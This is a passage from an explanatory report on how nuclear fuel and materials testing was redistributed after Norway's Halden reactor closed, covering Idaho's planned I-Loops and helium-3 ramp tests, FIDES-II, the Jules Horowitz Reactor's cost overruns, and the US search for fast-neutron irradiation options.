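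The laboratory plans two I-Loops, one to reproduce the conditions in a pressurised water reactor and one for those in a boiling water reactor. They should reach 320 °C and 155 bar, with adjustable water chemistry and instruments for temperature, pressure, swelling and changes in length, according to *Deployment of additional LWR test loops and BWR / Ramp testing* (Oldham, 2023). Each loop has room for four rods side by side, or up to 16 if experimenters stack short rods.

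An I-Loop would be a fairly close match for a single loop at Halden, but Halden usually ran ten. With Loop 2A, Idaho would have three separate water circuits for civilian fuel. Halden did only light-water reactor work, whereas ATR also serves the Navy, universities and other programmes. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology has a small reactor with water loops, which some fuel companies already use, but it has limited room to test complete fuel rods.

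The boiling-water loop matters most to companies such as General Electric–Hitachi, because Halden's closure left them without a realistic place to test. *Boiling Water Reactor Testing Capability in the Advanced Test Reactor* (Oldham, Durtschi and colleagues, 2024) describes the first planned experiment, on dryout, in which steam covers a rod and stops the water from cooling it properly. Experimenters would run 12 rods for three to six cycles of about 60 days each. In a later cycle at higher power, they would reduce the flow until steam filled more than 99 per cent of the volume around the rods and the inside of the cladding reached roughly 600 to 700 °C. They would then restore normal conditions and keep the rods running to see whether fuel that has briefly dried out can go back into service. No ATR experiment has yet demonstrated boiling flow, so the laboratory plans to test the equipment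 outside the reactor first, with electrically heated rods.

### From 2022 to 2028

The date for the I-Loops has moved several times. The U.S. Department of Energy's environmental review, *I-Loop Deployment in the Advanced Test Reactor R2*, originally placed their installation in a long outage in 2021. Jensen and colleagues wanted at least two by 2022. In November 2023 Worrall and colleagues expected them to operate by 2026, and a month later Oldham's schedule showed completion in March 2026 and commissioning tests in June. Idaho National Laboratory was installing equipment by May 2024. An undated timeline from the laboratory now lists their deployment under 2028.

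The laboratory did finish one essential step in July 2021, when it fitted a new plate with eight extra openings for experiments in the lid of the reactor vessel. The old plate had no openings for the I-positions, and staff can replace the plate only when they renew the inside of the core. Idaho National Laboratory does not expect another such outage until about 2038, so missing the one in 2021 would have delayed the loops far more than the later slippage has.

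Even the new openings are not directly above the I-positions, so the pipe has to shift sideways by about 18 centimetres as it descends. Engineers have therefore designed the six-metre assembly that carries the rods with joints that bend. Each loop also needs its own pumps, pipes and heat exchangers in a room outside the reactor vessel. These are ordinary engineering problems, but because of them an existing reactor with spare neutrons could not readily replace Halden.

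In 2018 the companies developing the simplest accident-tolerant fuels aimed to load them into a third of a commercial core by about 2025. Because of the delay, the I-Loops will arrive too late to support that date, but they could still help with later designs and with attempts to run fuel for longer. Meanwhile, testing continues in Loop 2A. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Enhanced Accident Tolerant Fuel (ATF) Commercial Nuclear Fuel* (February 2026) described an expanded series of tests there, with four tiers of samples.

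### Power ramps with helium-3

Ramp tests, which show how quickly operators can safely raise a rod's power, are harder to move to Idaho than long irradiations. ATR already has a mechanism that changes a rod's power by driving the rod in and out of the core, but the mechanism will not fit in the I-positions because other structures are in the way. The laboratory therefore plans to use Halden's method of controlling the rod's power with helium-3, which absorbs neutrons.

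Worrall and colleagues simulated this with a fresh uranium dioxide rod about 25 centimetres long, enriched to 4 per cent uranium-235. They fitted a formula to the results:

q = 9.653 × P × exp(−0.192 × √p)

Here q is the rod's power in watts per centimetre, P is the power of the nearest lobe in megawatts, and p is the pressure of the helium-3 in atmospheres. With no gas, the exponential term is 1, so the rod produces 9.653 W/cm for every megawatt in the lobe, and adding gas reduces that figure.

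At 55 MW the rod would produce 9.653 × 55 = 531 W/cm with no gas. At a pressure of 75.6 atmospheres, the exponential term is 0.188, which reduces the power to 100 W/cm. At 25.9 atmospheres, the term is 0.376 and the power is 200 W/cm. The table gives the pressure needed for several rod powers.

| Rod power | Lobe at 25 MW | Lobe at 40 MW | Lobe at 55 MW | Lobe at 70 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 W/cm | 21.1 atm | 49.5 atm | 75.6 atm | 99.0 atm |
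| 200 W/cm | 1.0 atm | 11.7 atm | 25.9 atm | 40.2 atm |
| 300 W/cm | Out of reach | 1.7 atm | 8.8 atm | 17.9 atm |
| 400 W/cm | Out of reach | Out of reach | 2.2 atm | 7.5 atm |
| 500 W/cm | Out of reach | Out of reach | 0.1 atm | 2.5 atm |
| Highest possible, with no gas | 241 W/cm | 386 W/cm | 531 W/cm | 676 W/cm |

Halden's usual ramp rate was 100 W/cm per minute. To go from 100 to 200 W/cm at that rate with the lobe at 55 MW, operators would have to lower the gas pressure by 49.7 atmospheres in one minute. Going from 400 to 500 W/cm takes a drop of only 2.1 atmospheres in the same time. The first drop is larger because, when there is a lot of gas, removing some still leaves enough to stop most of the neutrons, whereas a small release lets many more through when little gas is left.

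During a test that raises the rod's power from 200 to 450 W/cm, the gas pressure would have to fall by about 17 atmospheres in the first minute, 6.6 in the second and 1.5 in the last half minute. A valve that released gas at a constant rate would make the power climb slowly at first and then much too fast. The control system therefore has to slow the release continuously, which Worrall and colleagues expect to be difficult.

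The rig is also hard to build and load. The water outside the gas chamber is at about 153 atmospheres, while the helium inside falls below one atmosphere near the top of the ramp. The chamber needs internal supports to stop its walls from buckling, and these must fit in the narrow gap around the rod. Technicians must also load used, highly radioactive fuel into the rig under water without damaging its sensors.

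### Why ordinary cycles are too weak

Halden's ramps typically peaked above 450 W/cm. In an ordinary ATR cycle the nearest lobe runs at no more than about 25 MW, so the formula gives a maximum of 9.653 × 25 = 241 W/cm with all the helium removed. Adjusting the gas can't raise the power further, because helium only blocks neutrons from the core. For the simulated rod to reach 450 W/cm, the lobe would have to run at 450 ÷ 9.653, or nearly 47 MW.

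The laboratory could increase the flux by putting extra fuel in a neighbouring position. Worrall and colleagues estimate a gain of about 10 per cent, which would bring the rod to around 265 W/cm in an ordinary cycle. More highly enriched fuel would also produce more power, but they did not calculate how much.

The practical option is to run ramps during ATR's high-power cycles, when the lobes in the southern part of the core reach roughly 50 to 60 MW. According to the Department of Energy's review, these cycles last about ten days and take place once or twice a year. Part of each cycle is spent at low power before the main tests. The lobe power then rises over several hours, and the helium system would have to compensate to keep the rod's power steady.

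Idaho can therefore probably reproduce the peak power of a Halden ramp, but only for a small part of the year. Operators could build up the rods' burnup in ordinary cycles and ramp them in a high-power one, but a company that wanted to repeat a failed test might have to wait months. The calculations also describe a conceptual rig, so they give good reason to think the method can work but do not show how evenly operators could raise the power in practice.

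### Accident tests in TREAT

Idaho National Laboratory's transient reactor, TREAT, is a better developed replacement for some of Halden's tests. The laboratory restarted it in 2017 and has since run about 20 fuel tests a year, according to ANS Nuclear Cafe's *Joint NEA project performs high-burnup test* (2025).

Until recently the fuel in these tests was either new or came from one of Idaho's own test reactors. On 14 May 2025 staff tested a fuel segment that had been used in a commercial plant. This was the first high-burnup test in the HERA project, which studies reactivity accidents, or sudden jumps in power. The project had previously tested six samples of new fuel, four in Idaho and two at the Nuclear Safety Research Reactor in Japan.

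Most earlier tests of this kind on high-burnup fuel used older cladding alloys, under conditions somewhat different from those expected in current reactors. Modern alloys should perform better, but operators want to keep fuel in the core for longer, which adds new uncertainties. HERA should show how large a power surge the newer cladding can survive and whether higher burnup lowers that limit. In April 2026, members of the project's parent programme saw the readings from a second high-burnup test in TREAT (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2026).

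These tests depended on turning long, used fuel rods into short test rods with their own instruments, a skill that Halden had helped to preserve. Drilling into the pellets to insert a thermometer is delicate because used pellets are full of cracks. Engineers at Risø in Denmark solved this by filling the rod with liquid carbon dioxide and freezing it in liquid nitrogen, which held the fragments together while they drilled. Risø passed the method to Halden in the early 1990s as its own reactor neared closure. Halden's staff later sold equipment to other laboratories, and after 2018 they helped Idaho design its own system.

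The early HERA tests do not replace Halden's loss-of-coolant experiments. Idaho National Laboratory planned a separate loop in TREAT for such experiments, which Jensen and colleagues expected by 2021. They said it would be the only such loop in the Western world.

An international programme called LOC-HBU now covers loss-of-coolant experiments on high-burnup fuel. More than ten organisations took part in a recent exercise to simulate these experiments, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA meeting focuses on irradiation experiments* (2025). Such exercises show where computer models give different results, and so which measurements would be most useful, but the measurements themselves have to come from experiments.

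### Belgium's BR2

In Europe, much of the remaining work falls to BR2, a test reactor at the Belgian nuclear research centre SCK CEN in Mol. Until 2015 it had a water loop, CALLISTO, for testing fuel rods in realistic coolant. When Halden closed, SCK CEN was designing a similar loop, with a target of mid-2020. It had also bought equipment from Halden for refitting used rods, but had not yet installed it.

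BR2 can also use a pressurised water capsule, a sealed container in which water carries heat away from the rod without passing through pumps and pipes outside the reactor. In past experiments, researchers took rods to intermediate burnups in the capsule and then ramped them with a helium-3 screen. A capsule can reproduce the pressure and temperature of a power plant more cheaply than a loop, but it gives less control over the water's chemistry and flow. It therefore works well for ramp tests but less well for long corrosion tests. SCK CEN expected to have the refurbished capsule ready by early 2020.

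BR2 has used highly enriched uranium, which a thief or a government could divert to weapons. In 2026 SCK CEN submitted a safety assessment to the Belgian regulators so that it could switch the reactor to less enriched fuel (gHale, 2026, *Operating Reactor on Lower Enriched Nuclear Fuel*). This suggests that the centre intends to keep BR2 running for some time.

### FIDES-II

The Nuclear Energy Agency coordinates much of this dispersed work through the Second Framework for Irradiation Experiments, or FIDES-II. Its members began discussing the need for a network in January 2018, five months before the decision to close Halden made it urgent. The framework had its fifth anniversary in 2026. It includes the European Commission and fourteen countries, among them the United States, Japan, South Korea, France and Belgium.

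FIDES-II has no reactor of its own. Members agree on a set of experiments for each three-year term and place them in reactors that already exist. By July 2025 they had used five materials test reactors, two pulsed reactors and one commercial plant. The term that began in April 2024 has nine programmes:

| Programme | Subject |
|---|---|
| P2M | Power ramps |
| HERA | Reactivity accidents |
| LOC-HBU | Accidents with high-burnup fuel, including loss of coolant |
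| INCA and MCA-ATF | Slow deformation of cladding under radiation |
| ATOMIC | New forms of fuel |
| INCREASE, phases 1 and 2 | Structural materials for light-water reactors |
| HITEC | Structural materials for advanced reactors |

The programmes listed cover most of the kinds of test Halden offered, but they are at different stages. HERA has results from used commercial fuel. By April 2026, the ramp programme, P2M, had carried out a test to qualify its instruments, and the first batch of ATOMIC samples had recently finished irradiation.

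Members pay fees totalling €13 million for the 2024–2027 term, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Second Framework for Irradiation Experiments (FIDES‑II)*. The agency values the whole programme at about €30 million. The rest presumably comes from the organisations that run the experiments and from other contributions.

A new three-year term of FIDES-II starts in April 2027. In autumn 2025 the members agreed to select proposals for it competitively. A technical advisory group ranked the proposals and drew up several possible programmes, and the governing board chose among these in April 2026. Halden's joint project also worked in three-year terms, but its members mainly decided what to do with one reactor, while the FIDES-II board can also choose where to do the work.

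### One reactor or many

FIDES-II spreads its work across several reactors, so if one closed, the programmes elsewhere could continue. Its members can also run similar experiments in different places, as HERA did with fresh fuel in Idaho and Japan. Differences between the results could reveal a faulty instrument or an effect peculiar to one reactor, a check that Halden's customers had little chance to make.

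However, if only one member's reactor can perform a test, the network protects that test against a reactor closure no better than Halden did. Loss-of-coolant experiments are nearly in this position, and tests in boiling water will be too until more than one suitable loop exists.

A single reactor also had practical advantages. At Halden, the same experienced team could follow an experiment for years. With several reactors, each team has to learn to build and calibrate its own rigs, and moving used fuel between countries is slow and expensive. FIDES-II tries to compensate by bringing the specialists together, for instance at a workshop on thermocouples during the April 2026 meeting. It also runs joint modelling exercises and opens those that use non-proprietary data to researchers outside the framework.

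The more serious weakness is financial. Fees of €13 million over three years, or about €4.3 million a year, can pay for experiments but would cover only a small fraction of the cost of keeping a large test reactor open. As at Halden, the members share the research, but the reactors' owners remain responsible for them and bear the financial risk, which is now spread over more owners.

### The Jules Horowitz Reactor

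The French government approved a new test reactor, the Jules Horowitz Reactor, in 2004, partly because Europe's existing test reactors were getting old. The French atomic energy commission, the CEA, is building it at Cadarache in southern France. The reactor will have a power of 100 MW, four times Halden's, and should test fuel under both steady and accident conditions and irradiate structural materials for long periods. Its designers plan to change the power of a test rod by moving the rod towards or away from the core, which avoids the difficulties of controlling helium pressure. The reactor could also supply up to half of Europe's molybdenum-99, which hospitals need for medical scans.

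Construction began in 2009. The reactor was due to start in 2013 but is now scheduled to start in 2032. *Le soutien public à la recherche et à l'innovation* (Rapin and Somon, 2026), a French Senate report, puts the first cost estimate at €464 million, which its summary, *Nucléaire de demain* (2026), rounds to €500 million. The estimate is now €6.1 billion, about thirteen times the original.

The experts the two senators interviewed gave several reasons for the overruns. Safety requirements became stricter during the project. The CEA also signed contracts for the main building work based on a preliminary design that later changed a great deal, so it had to keep renegotiating and paying for alterations. Some major contractors withdrew partway through. The senators called for an independent review of the overruns, like the one the electricity company EDF commissioned after the cost of its Flamanville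 3 power reactor rose from €3.3 billion to €13.2 billion.

The way France shared the reactor's cost made matters worse for the CEA. In 2007 the CEA formed a consortium with partners from France and four other European countries, and others joined later. The CEA was to pay half of an expected €616 million, and the partners would pay the rest in return for rights to part of the reactor's testing capacity. But their contracts did not require them to share any overruns, so the CEA, and thus largely the French state, has had to cover the additional €5.5 billion, while the partners keep their full shares of the capacity.

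The state's contribution averaged €51 million a year from 2007 to 2017 and €158 million a year from 2018 to 2025. Since 2025 the government has also given the project part of the revenue from a tax on nuclear installations, and in 2026 it added part of the taxes on electricity and gas. Even so, the CEA expects to be €753 million short for 2027 to 2030. Rapin and Somon want a published multi-year plan and a contribution from Euratom, the European nuclear community, since companies across Europe would use the reactor.

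EDF has provided some of the missing money by paying for tests in advance, which will reduce the reactor's later income. It originally paid €100 million for a fifth of the testing capacity, and in 2021 and 2025 it agreed to advance a further €155 million. Repaying the advances with €7 million of tests a year would take 22 years. The CEA had projected that income would just cover running costs of €130 million a year, so the lost income would leave a deficit of about 5 per cent throughout that period.

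The projection also assumes that the Jules Horowitz Reactor will sell €88 million of experiments a year, or 68 per cent of its income. Halden relied on private contracts for only about 40 per cent and still suffered when demand fell. The Jules Horowitz Reactor may attract more customers because it will be newer and have fewer competitors, but it would also depend on them more. A state agency can survive a bad year more easily than a Norwegian foundation could, if the government is willing to pay.

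Until 2032, European developers will rely mainly on BR2 and on the High Flux Reactor at Petten in the Netherlands. The fuel company Framatome told the senators that age could force both to close after the 2030s. If the new reactor opens on its present schedule, all three should be able to run at the same time for several years, so researchers can compare their results. Another delay as long as the one so far would push its opening to 2051, when both older reactors may have closed.

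## Why US developers looked abroad for fast-neutron tests

The reactors that have taken over Halden's work slow their neutrons with water or graphite, so none of them can properly reproduce the conditions inside a fast reactor. The United States shut its last two fast test reactors in 1992 and 1994. After that, developers who wanted a strong flux of fast neutrons had to send their samples abroad, and several US projects used BOR-60, a Russian reactor from the 1960s. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made using BOR-60 impractical. The main alternative, Joyo in Japan, has not run since 2007.

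### Heat and damage in the wrong places

*AFC Metallic Fuel Research and Development 5-Year Plan* (Jensen, Porter and colleagues, 2025) describes how the US national laboratories intend to test metal fuel for sodium-cooled fast reactors. The laboratories' main difficulty is that every US reactor suitable for long irradiation tests uses water and runs on slow neutrons.

Slow neutrons split uranium-235 so readily that few of them get far into a fuel rod. The outer layer absorbs them and shields the middle, an effect called self-shielding, so most of the heat arises near the surface. Fast neutrons pass through more easily and heat the fuel almost evenly. For a solid cylinder that produces heat evenly, the difference in temperature between centre and surface is

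ΔT = q ÷ (4πk)

where q is the power per centimetre of rod and k is the fuel's ability to conduct heat. With round numbers for a metal fuel, 400 watts per centimetre and a conductivity of 0.2 watts per centimetre per degree, the centre is about 160 °C hotter than the surface. If the same heat arose entirely in a thin outer skin, the centre would be no hotter than the surface. Fuel in a water-cooled test reactor falls somewhere between the two.

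US developers favour uranium-zirconium fuel, whose ingredients move when one part is hotter than another. Where the fuel is hot enough, zirconium migrates towards the centre, which changes the local melting point and how well the fuel conducts heat. A test rod whose temperatures differ from those in a fast reactor can therefore end up with a different internal structure, even at the same burnup.

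In a slow-neutron reactor, the cladding receives too little damage relative to the fuel's burnup. Atoms in the steel also capture slow neutrons and turn into other elements, which happens much less in a fast reactor.

The Nuclear Energy Advisory Committee's *Assessment of Missions and Requirements for a New U.S. Test Reactor* (2016) compared the fast flux of reactors in the United States and abroad. The strongest US source is the High Flux Isotope Reactor (HFIR) at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. Its best position with useful room has only about half the reactor's peak flux, and materials there take roughly 6 displacements per atom (dpa) of damage a year. Designers of advanced reactors typically want materials that can withstand more than 100 dpa.

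| Reactor | Coolant | Highest fast flux (neutrons/cm²/s) | Damage rate (dpa a year) | Time to reach 100 dpa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Test Reactor, Idaho | Water | 5 × 10¹⁴ | About 6 at full power | 18 years |
| HFIR, Tennessee | Water | 10 × 10¹⁴ (5.3 × 10¹⁴ in the best roomy position) | About 6 | 17 years |
| BOR-60, Russia | Sodium | 37 × 10¹⁴ | Up to 42 | 2.4 years |
| Joyo, Japan | Sodium | 40 × 10¹⁴ | Up to 45 | 2.2 years |

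Only the damage rate for HFIR comes from the committee. The others are rough estimates that scale the HFIR rate in proportion to flux, so the BOR-60 figure is 6 × 37 ÷ 5.3, or about 42. The estimates for the two fast reactors are upper limits, because reactors stop to refuel, most samples are not at the point of highest flux, and a fast neutron in a sodium-cooled core tends to carry somewhat less energy than one in HFIR. Even at half these rates, a sample would reach 100 dpa in less than five years.

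The Advanced Test Reactor (ATR) usually produces a lower flux than the table shows, because the table's figure is for the full 250 MW and the reactor rarely runs at that power, according to O'Kelly (2021) in *The Advanced Test Reactor*. He gives a flux of 2.2 × 10¹⁴ for the best positions at 110 MW, counting only neutrons above 1 million electronvolts. Scaling the damage rate down with the power gives about 2.5 dpa a year, so a sample would need 40 years to reach 100 dpa.

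The Nuclear Energy Advisory Committee saw no realistic way to raise the flux of the existing reactors, which already depend on highly enriched uranium that the government wants to replace. The committee also tentatively concluded that fitting these reactors with loops of flowing sodium, lead or molten salt might be impossibly difficult.

### The closure of FFTF and EBR-II

The Fast Flux Test Facility (FFTF), a 400 MW sodium-cooled reactor at Hanford in Washington State, operated from 1982 to 1992. The government built it to test fuel and materials for breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they consume. After the US breeder programme collapsed, FFTF continued to test advanced fuels for some years, according to *FFTF Technical Documents for Gateway for Accelerated Innovation in Nuclear (GAIN)* (Nielsen and Omberg, 2021).

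FFTF was large enough to test complete fuel assemblies, and its staff could repeat a test with an improved design. The standard stainless steel cladding swelled at high doses. A version containing titanium began to swell later, and a chromium steel called HT9 hardly swelled at all. In one experiment with HT9 cladding, fuel reached a burnup of about 232 gigawatt-days per tonne, meaning roughly a quarter of its heavy atoms had split. The pins' diameter grew by as little as 1.5 per cent along the fuel. The operators then filled part of the core with assemblies of this kind and ran them for three years.

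Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II) in Idaho closed in 1994, when the Department of Energy abruptly ended a programme to develop fast reactors with recyclable metal fuel. The programme's engineers had already written the safety case for a new type of core at EBR-II, but they never used it.

Research on metal fuel resumed around 2001 without a fast reactor to support it. Most published measurements of radiation damage in structural materials stop below 50 displacements per atom (dpa), according to slides in *Accessing the High Damage Regime with Ion Irradiation in the SNAP Program* (2022) from GAIN, a Department of Energy programme that gives nuclear companies access to the department's laboratories. A later project, described in Nuclear Science User Facilities' *Critical database development of high dose microstructure evolution in irradiated advanced steels*, examined steel that had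 received up to 86 dpa in a fast reactor. Its researchers expected to produce the first neutron data above 50 dpa for HT9 and a similar steel since the FFTF and EBR-II experiments.

Developers disagreed about how much the missing reactor mattered. AREVA, GE-Hitachi, TerraPower and Terrestrial Energy told the Nuclear Energy Advisory Committee they could bring their designs to market without a new test reactor, though GE-Hitachi's view depended on regulators accepting the old results from EBR-II. The Department of Energy's *Record of Decision for the Final Versatile Test Reactor Environmental Impact Statement* (2022) called the lack of fast-neutron testing "a significant national strategic risk", but the department was arguing for a reactor it wanted to build. The companies' answers suggest that developers could do without fast-neutron tests if they stayed close to the old fuels, but had more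 reason to look abroad if they wanted a new alloy or a higher radiation dose.

### Delays at foreign reactors

TerraPower was already relying on foreign reactors in 2016. It told the committee that this was becoming quite problematic, with significant delays for technical and non-technical reasons. Several other companies had trouble getting enough testing time abroad.

US export controls were one likely source of delay for tests abroad. Part 810 of the Department of Energy's regulations covers the transfer of nuclear technology and assistance to other countries. In 2017 the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a US think tank, complained that the Secretary of Energy had to approve even minor actions under these rules, which added substantial time. By contrast, commissioners at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which controls exports of nuclear materials and equipment, did not review every application.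 A foreign test can involve both agencies, because the reactor's staff need the sample and enough technical information to irradiate it safely.

Samples tested abroad also have to be shipped back. Irradiated steel is radioactive, and irradiated fuel is far more radioactive and contains material that governments guard closely. Jensen and colleagues consider shipping irradiated fuel between countries a significant obstacle, even when the other country is an ally.

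### BOR-60

BOR-60 is a 60 MW sodium-cooled reactor at a state research institute in Dimitrovgrad, about 800 kilometres east of Moscow. It has operated since 1969. Its high flux made it attractive, but its largest test position was only 4.4 centimetres wide and 45 centimetres high, and US developers of fast reactors wanted more than a metre.

The best-documented US work using BOR-60 concerned steel. In a project funded by the Department of Energy, researchers compared steel irradiated in the reactor with steel bombarded with ions, and TerraPower arranged for the irradiated samples to return to the United States. Some were discs 3 millimetres across and a quarter of a millimetre thick. *Shear Punch Testing of BOR-60 Irradiated TEM Specimens* (2017) reports strength tests on discs irradiated to about 16 dpa at roughly 370 or 400 °C. Reyes-Zacarias, Taller and Zinkle later studied HT9 and two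 other alloys irradiated in BOR-60 to doses from 17 to 72 dpa.

The dose and temperature of the discs were estimates from computer models, which TerraPower was still refining when the strength tests were complete. This weakness is common in irradiation tests because small sealed capsules often have no instruments. It matters more when the reactor is in another country, because the customer depends on the operator's records to reconstruct the test conditions. Temperature errors can be serious for steel because its swelling depends strongly on temperature.

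Relations between the two governments were already getting worse before the invasion. Physics World's *US unfazed by Russia ending reactor co-operation* reported that Russia had ended an agreement between the Department of Energy and Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, on converting research reactors to less enriched fuel, and that the agreement had already been on hold since 2014. It was unrelated to access to BOR-60, and the shared work on steel continued to produce results after the agreement ended.

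The break with Russia was sharper in 2022, when TerraPower cut ties with Tenex, the Russian company due to supply enriched uranium for its first plant, according to Physics Today's *DOE plans bomb-grade uranium fuel for Idaho reactor*. By March 2025 Jensen and colleagues considered Joyo the only existing sodium-cooled fast reactor available to the United States "under present geopolitical circumstances", which ruled out Russia's BOR-60. Samples that had already left Russia were still useful, and the US laboratories planned further work on them, but they could no longer irradiate new alloys in BOR-60.

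### MBIR

Rosatom is building MBIR, a 150 MW successor to BOR-60, at the same site. It should be able to test samples in lead, lead-bismuth and gas as well as sodium, and to complete tests several times faster than existing reactors. The Atlantic Council's *The imperative of the Versatile Test Reactor for nuclear innovation* (2023) gave a start date as early as 2027. Nuclear Engineering International's *MBIR fast reactor nears completion* later reported that construction was more than 80 per cent complete and gave a date of 2028. Workers were still installing equipment in the main cooling circuit in early 2026, so that date may slip too.

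Members of an international consortium will get priority access to MBIR. In its slides, IRC MBIR (2021), the research centre that Rosatom is forming around the reactor, offered members the use of BOR-60 until MBIR was ready. Rosatom's *MBIR Attracts Global Interest* (2026) reports that a nuclear physics institute in Uzbekistan, a Chinese company and the Arab Atomic Energy Agency had recently joined. A US developer seems unlikely to join while the Idaho laboratory treats Russian reactors as unavailable. MBIR could therefore widen the gap between countries that can test new fast-reactor materials and those that cannot.

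### Joyo

The Joyo reactor in Oarai, north-east of Tokyo, first sustained a chain reaction in 1977. Its fast flux is slightly higher than BOR-60's. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) stopped it in 2007 because of damaged equipment and has since had to show that it meets stricter safety rules.

JAEA obtained local governments' consent for the necessary construction work and hoped to restart the Joyo reactor between October 2026 and March 2027, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Joyo fast reactor prepares for restart*. In March 2026 the Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) noted that the nuclear regulator was still reviewing the design and construction plan. The regulator then asked for detailed geological data to support the earthquake-protection work, and in April JAEA postponed the restart a second time. Jiji Press' *JAEA Postpones Restart of Fast Reactor Joyo Again* reported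 that the agency would announce a new date at the end of 2026 or later.

Even a working Joyo would meet only some of the US need. Under its existing safety analysis, steel samples would be fairly easy to test but experimental fuel would be difficult. The US metal-fuel programme expects only modest space there and plans to use it for two steels, HT9 and the newer 14YWT, which is strengthened by tiny oxide particles. Jensen and colleagues hope that Joyo might later accept test rods of metal fuel, particularly if JAEA changed the reactor's own fuel from mixed oxide to metal. They also warn that its long-term fuel supply and operating plans are uncertain.

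### China and India

The China Experimental Fast Reactor (CEFR) near Beijing first sustained a chain reaction in 2010. India's Fast Breeder Test Reactor (FBTR) at Kalpakkam did so in 1985. Both are sodium-cooled and could in principle expose samples to fast neutrons, but they mainly serve their own countries' fast-reactor programmes.

The Nuclear Energy Advisory Committee said that US developers could not readily use foreign fast reactors, partly because some were in countries with "problematic civil nuclear relationships". It nevertheless suggested in 2016 that the Department of Energy consider asking organisations in Russia and India about access. Nine years later, the Idaho-led planners still did not count India's FBTR or China's CEFR as available. India has kept FBTR outside international safeguards, the inspections that check that nuclear material stays in civilian use, and this complicates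 any exchange of fuel. India and China are also developing their own metal fuels, so a US company might have to share design details with a competitor.

### Filtering out slow neutrons

The closest substitutes for a fast reactor use ATR but change the mix of slow and fast neutrons that reaches the fuel. In the simplest version, experimenters put short fuel rods of normal diameter inside a basket lined with cadmium, a metal that absorbs slow neutrons. The neutrons that get through are faster on average and heat the fuel more evenly. Experimenters adjust the uranium enrichment to give the right power and leave a gas-filled gap around the rod to raise its temperature.

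Testing fuel in a cadmium basket works well for many questions about the fuel itself, such as how its ingredients move or how a different manufacturing method affects its behaviour. However, small errors in the width of the gas gap make the temperature uncertain. More importantly, the cadmium removes slow neutrons without adding fast ones, so these tests cannot show how the cladding swells or loses strength at high doses.

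The proposed Boosted Energy Advanced Spectrum Test (BEAST) device would add fast neutrons. Rings of extra fuel plates inside ATR would absorb slow neutrons and release fast ones through fission, and a cadmium basket would absorb many of the remaining slow neutrons. BEAST could hold several large fuel pins. Jensen and colleagues call it the best simulation of a fast reactor possible in the existing test reactors, but they expect it to give the cladding at most about half the fast-neutron exposure that cladding receives over its full life in a fast reactor.

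BEAST would also be expensive. It would occupy one of ATR's best positions for at least a few years and need new booster fuel every year. It could not reproduce the flow of coolant around the pins without a sodium loop, which would require a massive further investment. BEAST is still being designed, and the five-year plan lists completion of the design in both year two and year five.

### Smaller samples that age faster

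Another approach, called Fission Accelerated Steady-state Testing (FAST), uses thinner rods to build up burnup faster. A rod with half the usual diameter has a quarter of the fuel per centimetre of length. If it produces the same power per centimetre, each cubic centimetre of fuel releases four times as much heat, so burnup rises four times as fast and reaches in two years a level that takes eight in a full-size rod.

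The temperatures can still be realistic because, at the same power per centimetre, an evenly heated thin rod has the same temperature difference between centre and surface (ΔT) as a thick one. A thin rod also has less self-shielding, so FAST does not need the cadmium basket.

The same temperature difference occurs over half the distance, so the temperature changes twice as steeply, which can exaggerate the movement of zirconium and other elements. Processes that depend on time at high temperature, such as slow chemical attack on the cladding, have only a quarter as long to act. For a given burnup, the cladding receives even less fast-neutron damage than in the older ATR tests. FAST can help researchers compare fuel designs and check computer models, but a good result does not show that a full-size pin would last its intended life.

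MiniFuel, an HFIR experiment, uses small fuel samples, such as discs and bare grains. These heat up almost uniformly, so researchers can study one process, such as swelling, without the effects of a steep temperature gradient or tight metal cladding. MiniFuel therefore cannot show how fuel and cladding behave together. When the laboratories wrote the 2025 plan, they had considered using MiniFuel to study swelling in metal fuel, but had no firm plan for another test of that fuel.

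### Ion beams

The fastest way to produce radiation damage in steel is to fire charged atoms (ions) at it from a particle accelerator. According to *US DOE IRP on Simulation of Neutron Irradiation*, a project summary from the British research funding agency UKRI, ions can deliver 200 displacements per atom (dpa) in days or weeks, while the High Flux Isotope Reactor (HFIR) would need about 33 years. The steel also comes out with little or no radioactivity, so researchers can examine it without heavy shielding.

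In *Ion irradiation testing of 14YWT ODS and HT-9* (2025), researchers irradiated samples with ions to a peak of 500 dpa at 450 °C, a temperature they were considering for the planned Joyo experiment. The structure of 14YWT changed little, while that of HT9 changed extensively. Such tests are a cheap way to rule out weak candidates before they take up scarce reactor space.

Because ions are electrically charged, they stop within a few thousandths of a millimetre of the surface, whereas a cladding wall is roughly half a millimetre thick. Researchers can see tiny cavities and other defects in the layer they damage under a microscope, but the layer is too thin to show how far a whole tube will stretch under pressure before it bursts, which a safety analysis must include.

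Ion beams damage steel much faster than a reactor does, which can also change the result. Displaced atoms have much less time to drift through the metal and gather, so experimenters usually heat the steel more than a reactor would to speed up the movement. But according to GAIN's slides, the traditional correction of an extra 120 °C did not reproduce the structure seen after neutron damage. Neutrons also create helium inside steel, which helps cavities form, so some laboratories inject helium into the sample with a second beam.

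Laboratories do not always get consistent results, even with the same steel. The International Atomic Energy Agency organised a comparison in which several laboratories irradiated samples of T91 steel under a common protocol. *International round robin on ion irradiation of alloy T91* reports that some laboratories departed from the protocol and that carbon contaminated most of the samples. One type of defect seemed to vary with the amount of carbon. The results still fell within the range of earlier studies, and other researchers have since reduced the contamination by coating the steel with a very thin layer of alumina.

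Researchers need a piece of the same steel from a fast reactor to check whether an ion beam has produced realistic damage. The T91 comparison used a sample from BOR-60 that had received 47 dpa at 376 °C, and BOR-60 was also the reference in GAIN's slides. Researchers can keep using old samples of familiar steels. For a new alloy that has never been in a fast reactor, they have to assume that the same relationship between ion and neutron damage applies, and the loss of BOR-60 makes this harder to check.

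### Using the first commercial plants

Jensen and colleagues conclude that fully qualifying a new metal fuel will require a true fast reactor. They think the older US design may need one too if a manufacturer makes it to a different specification. Besides Joyo, they suggest putting test rods in the first commercial fast reactors, such as TerraPower's Natrium plant in Wyoming and Oklo's Aurora plant in Idaho. The Aurora site is attractive because irradiated rods could probably reach the laboratory's examination facilities without using public roads.

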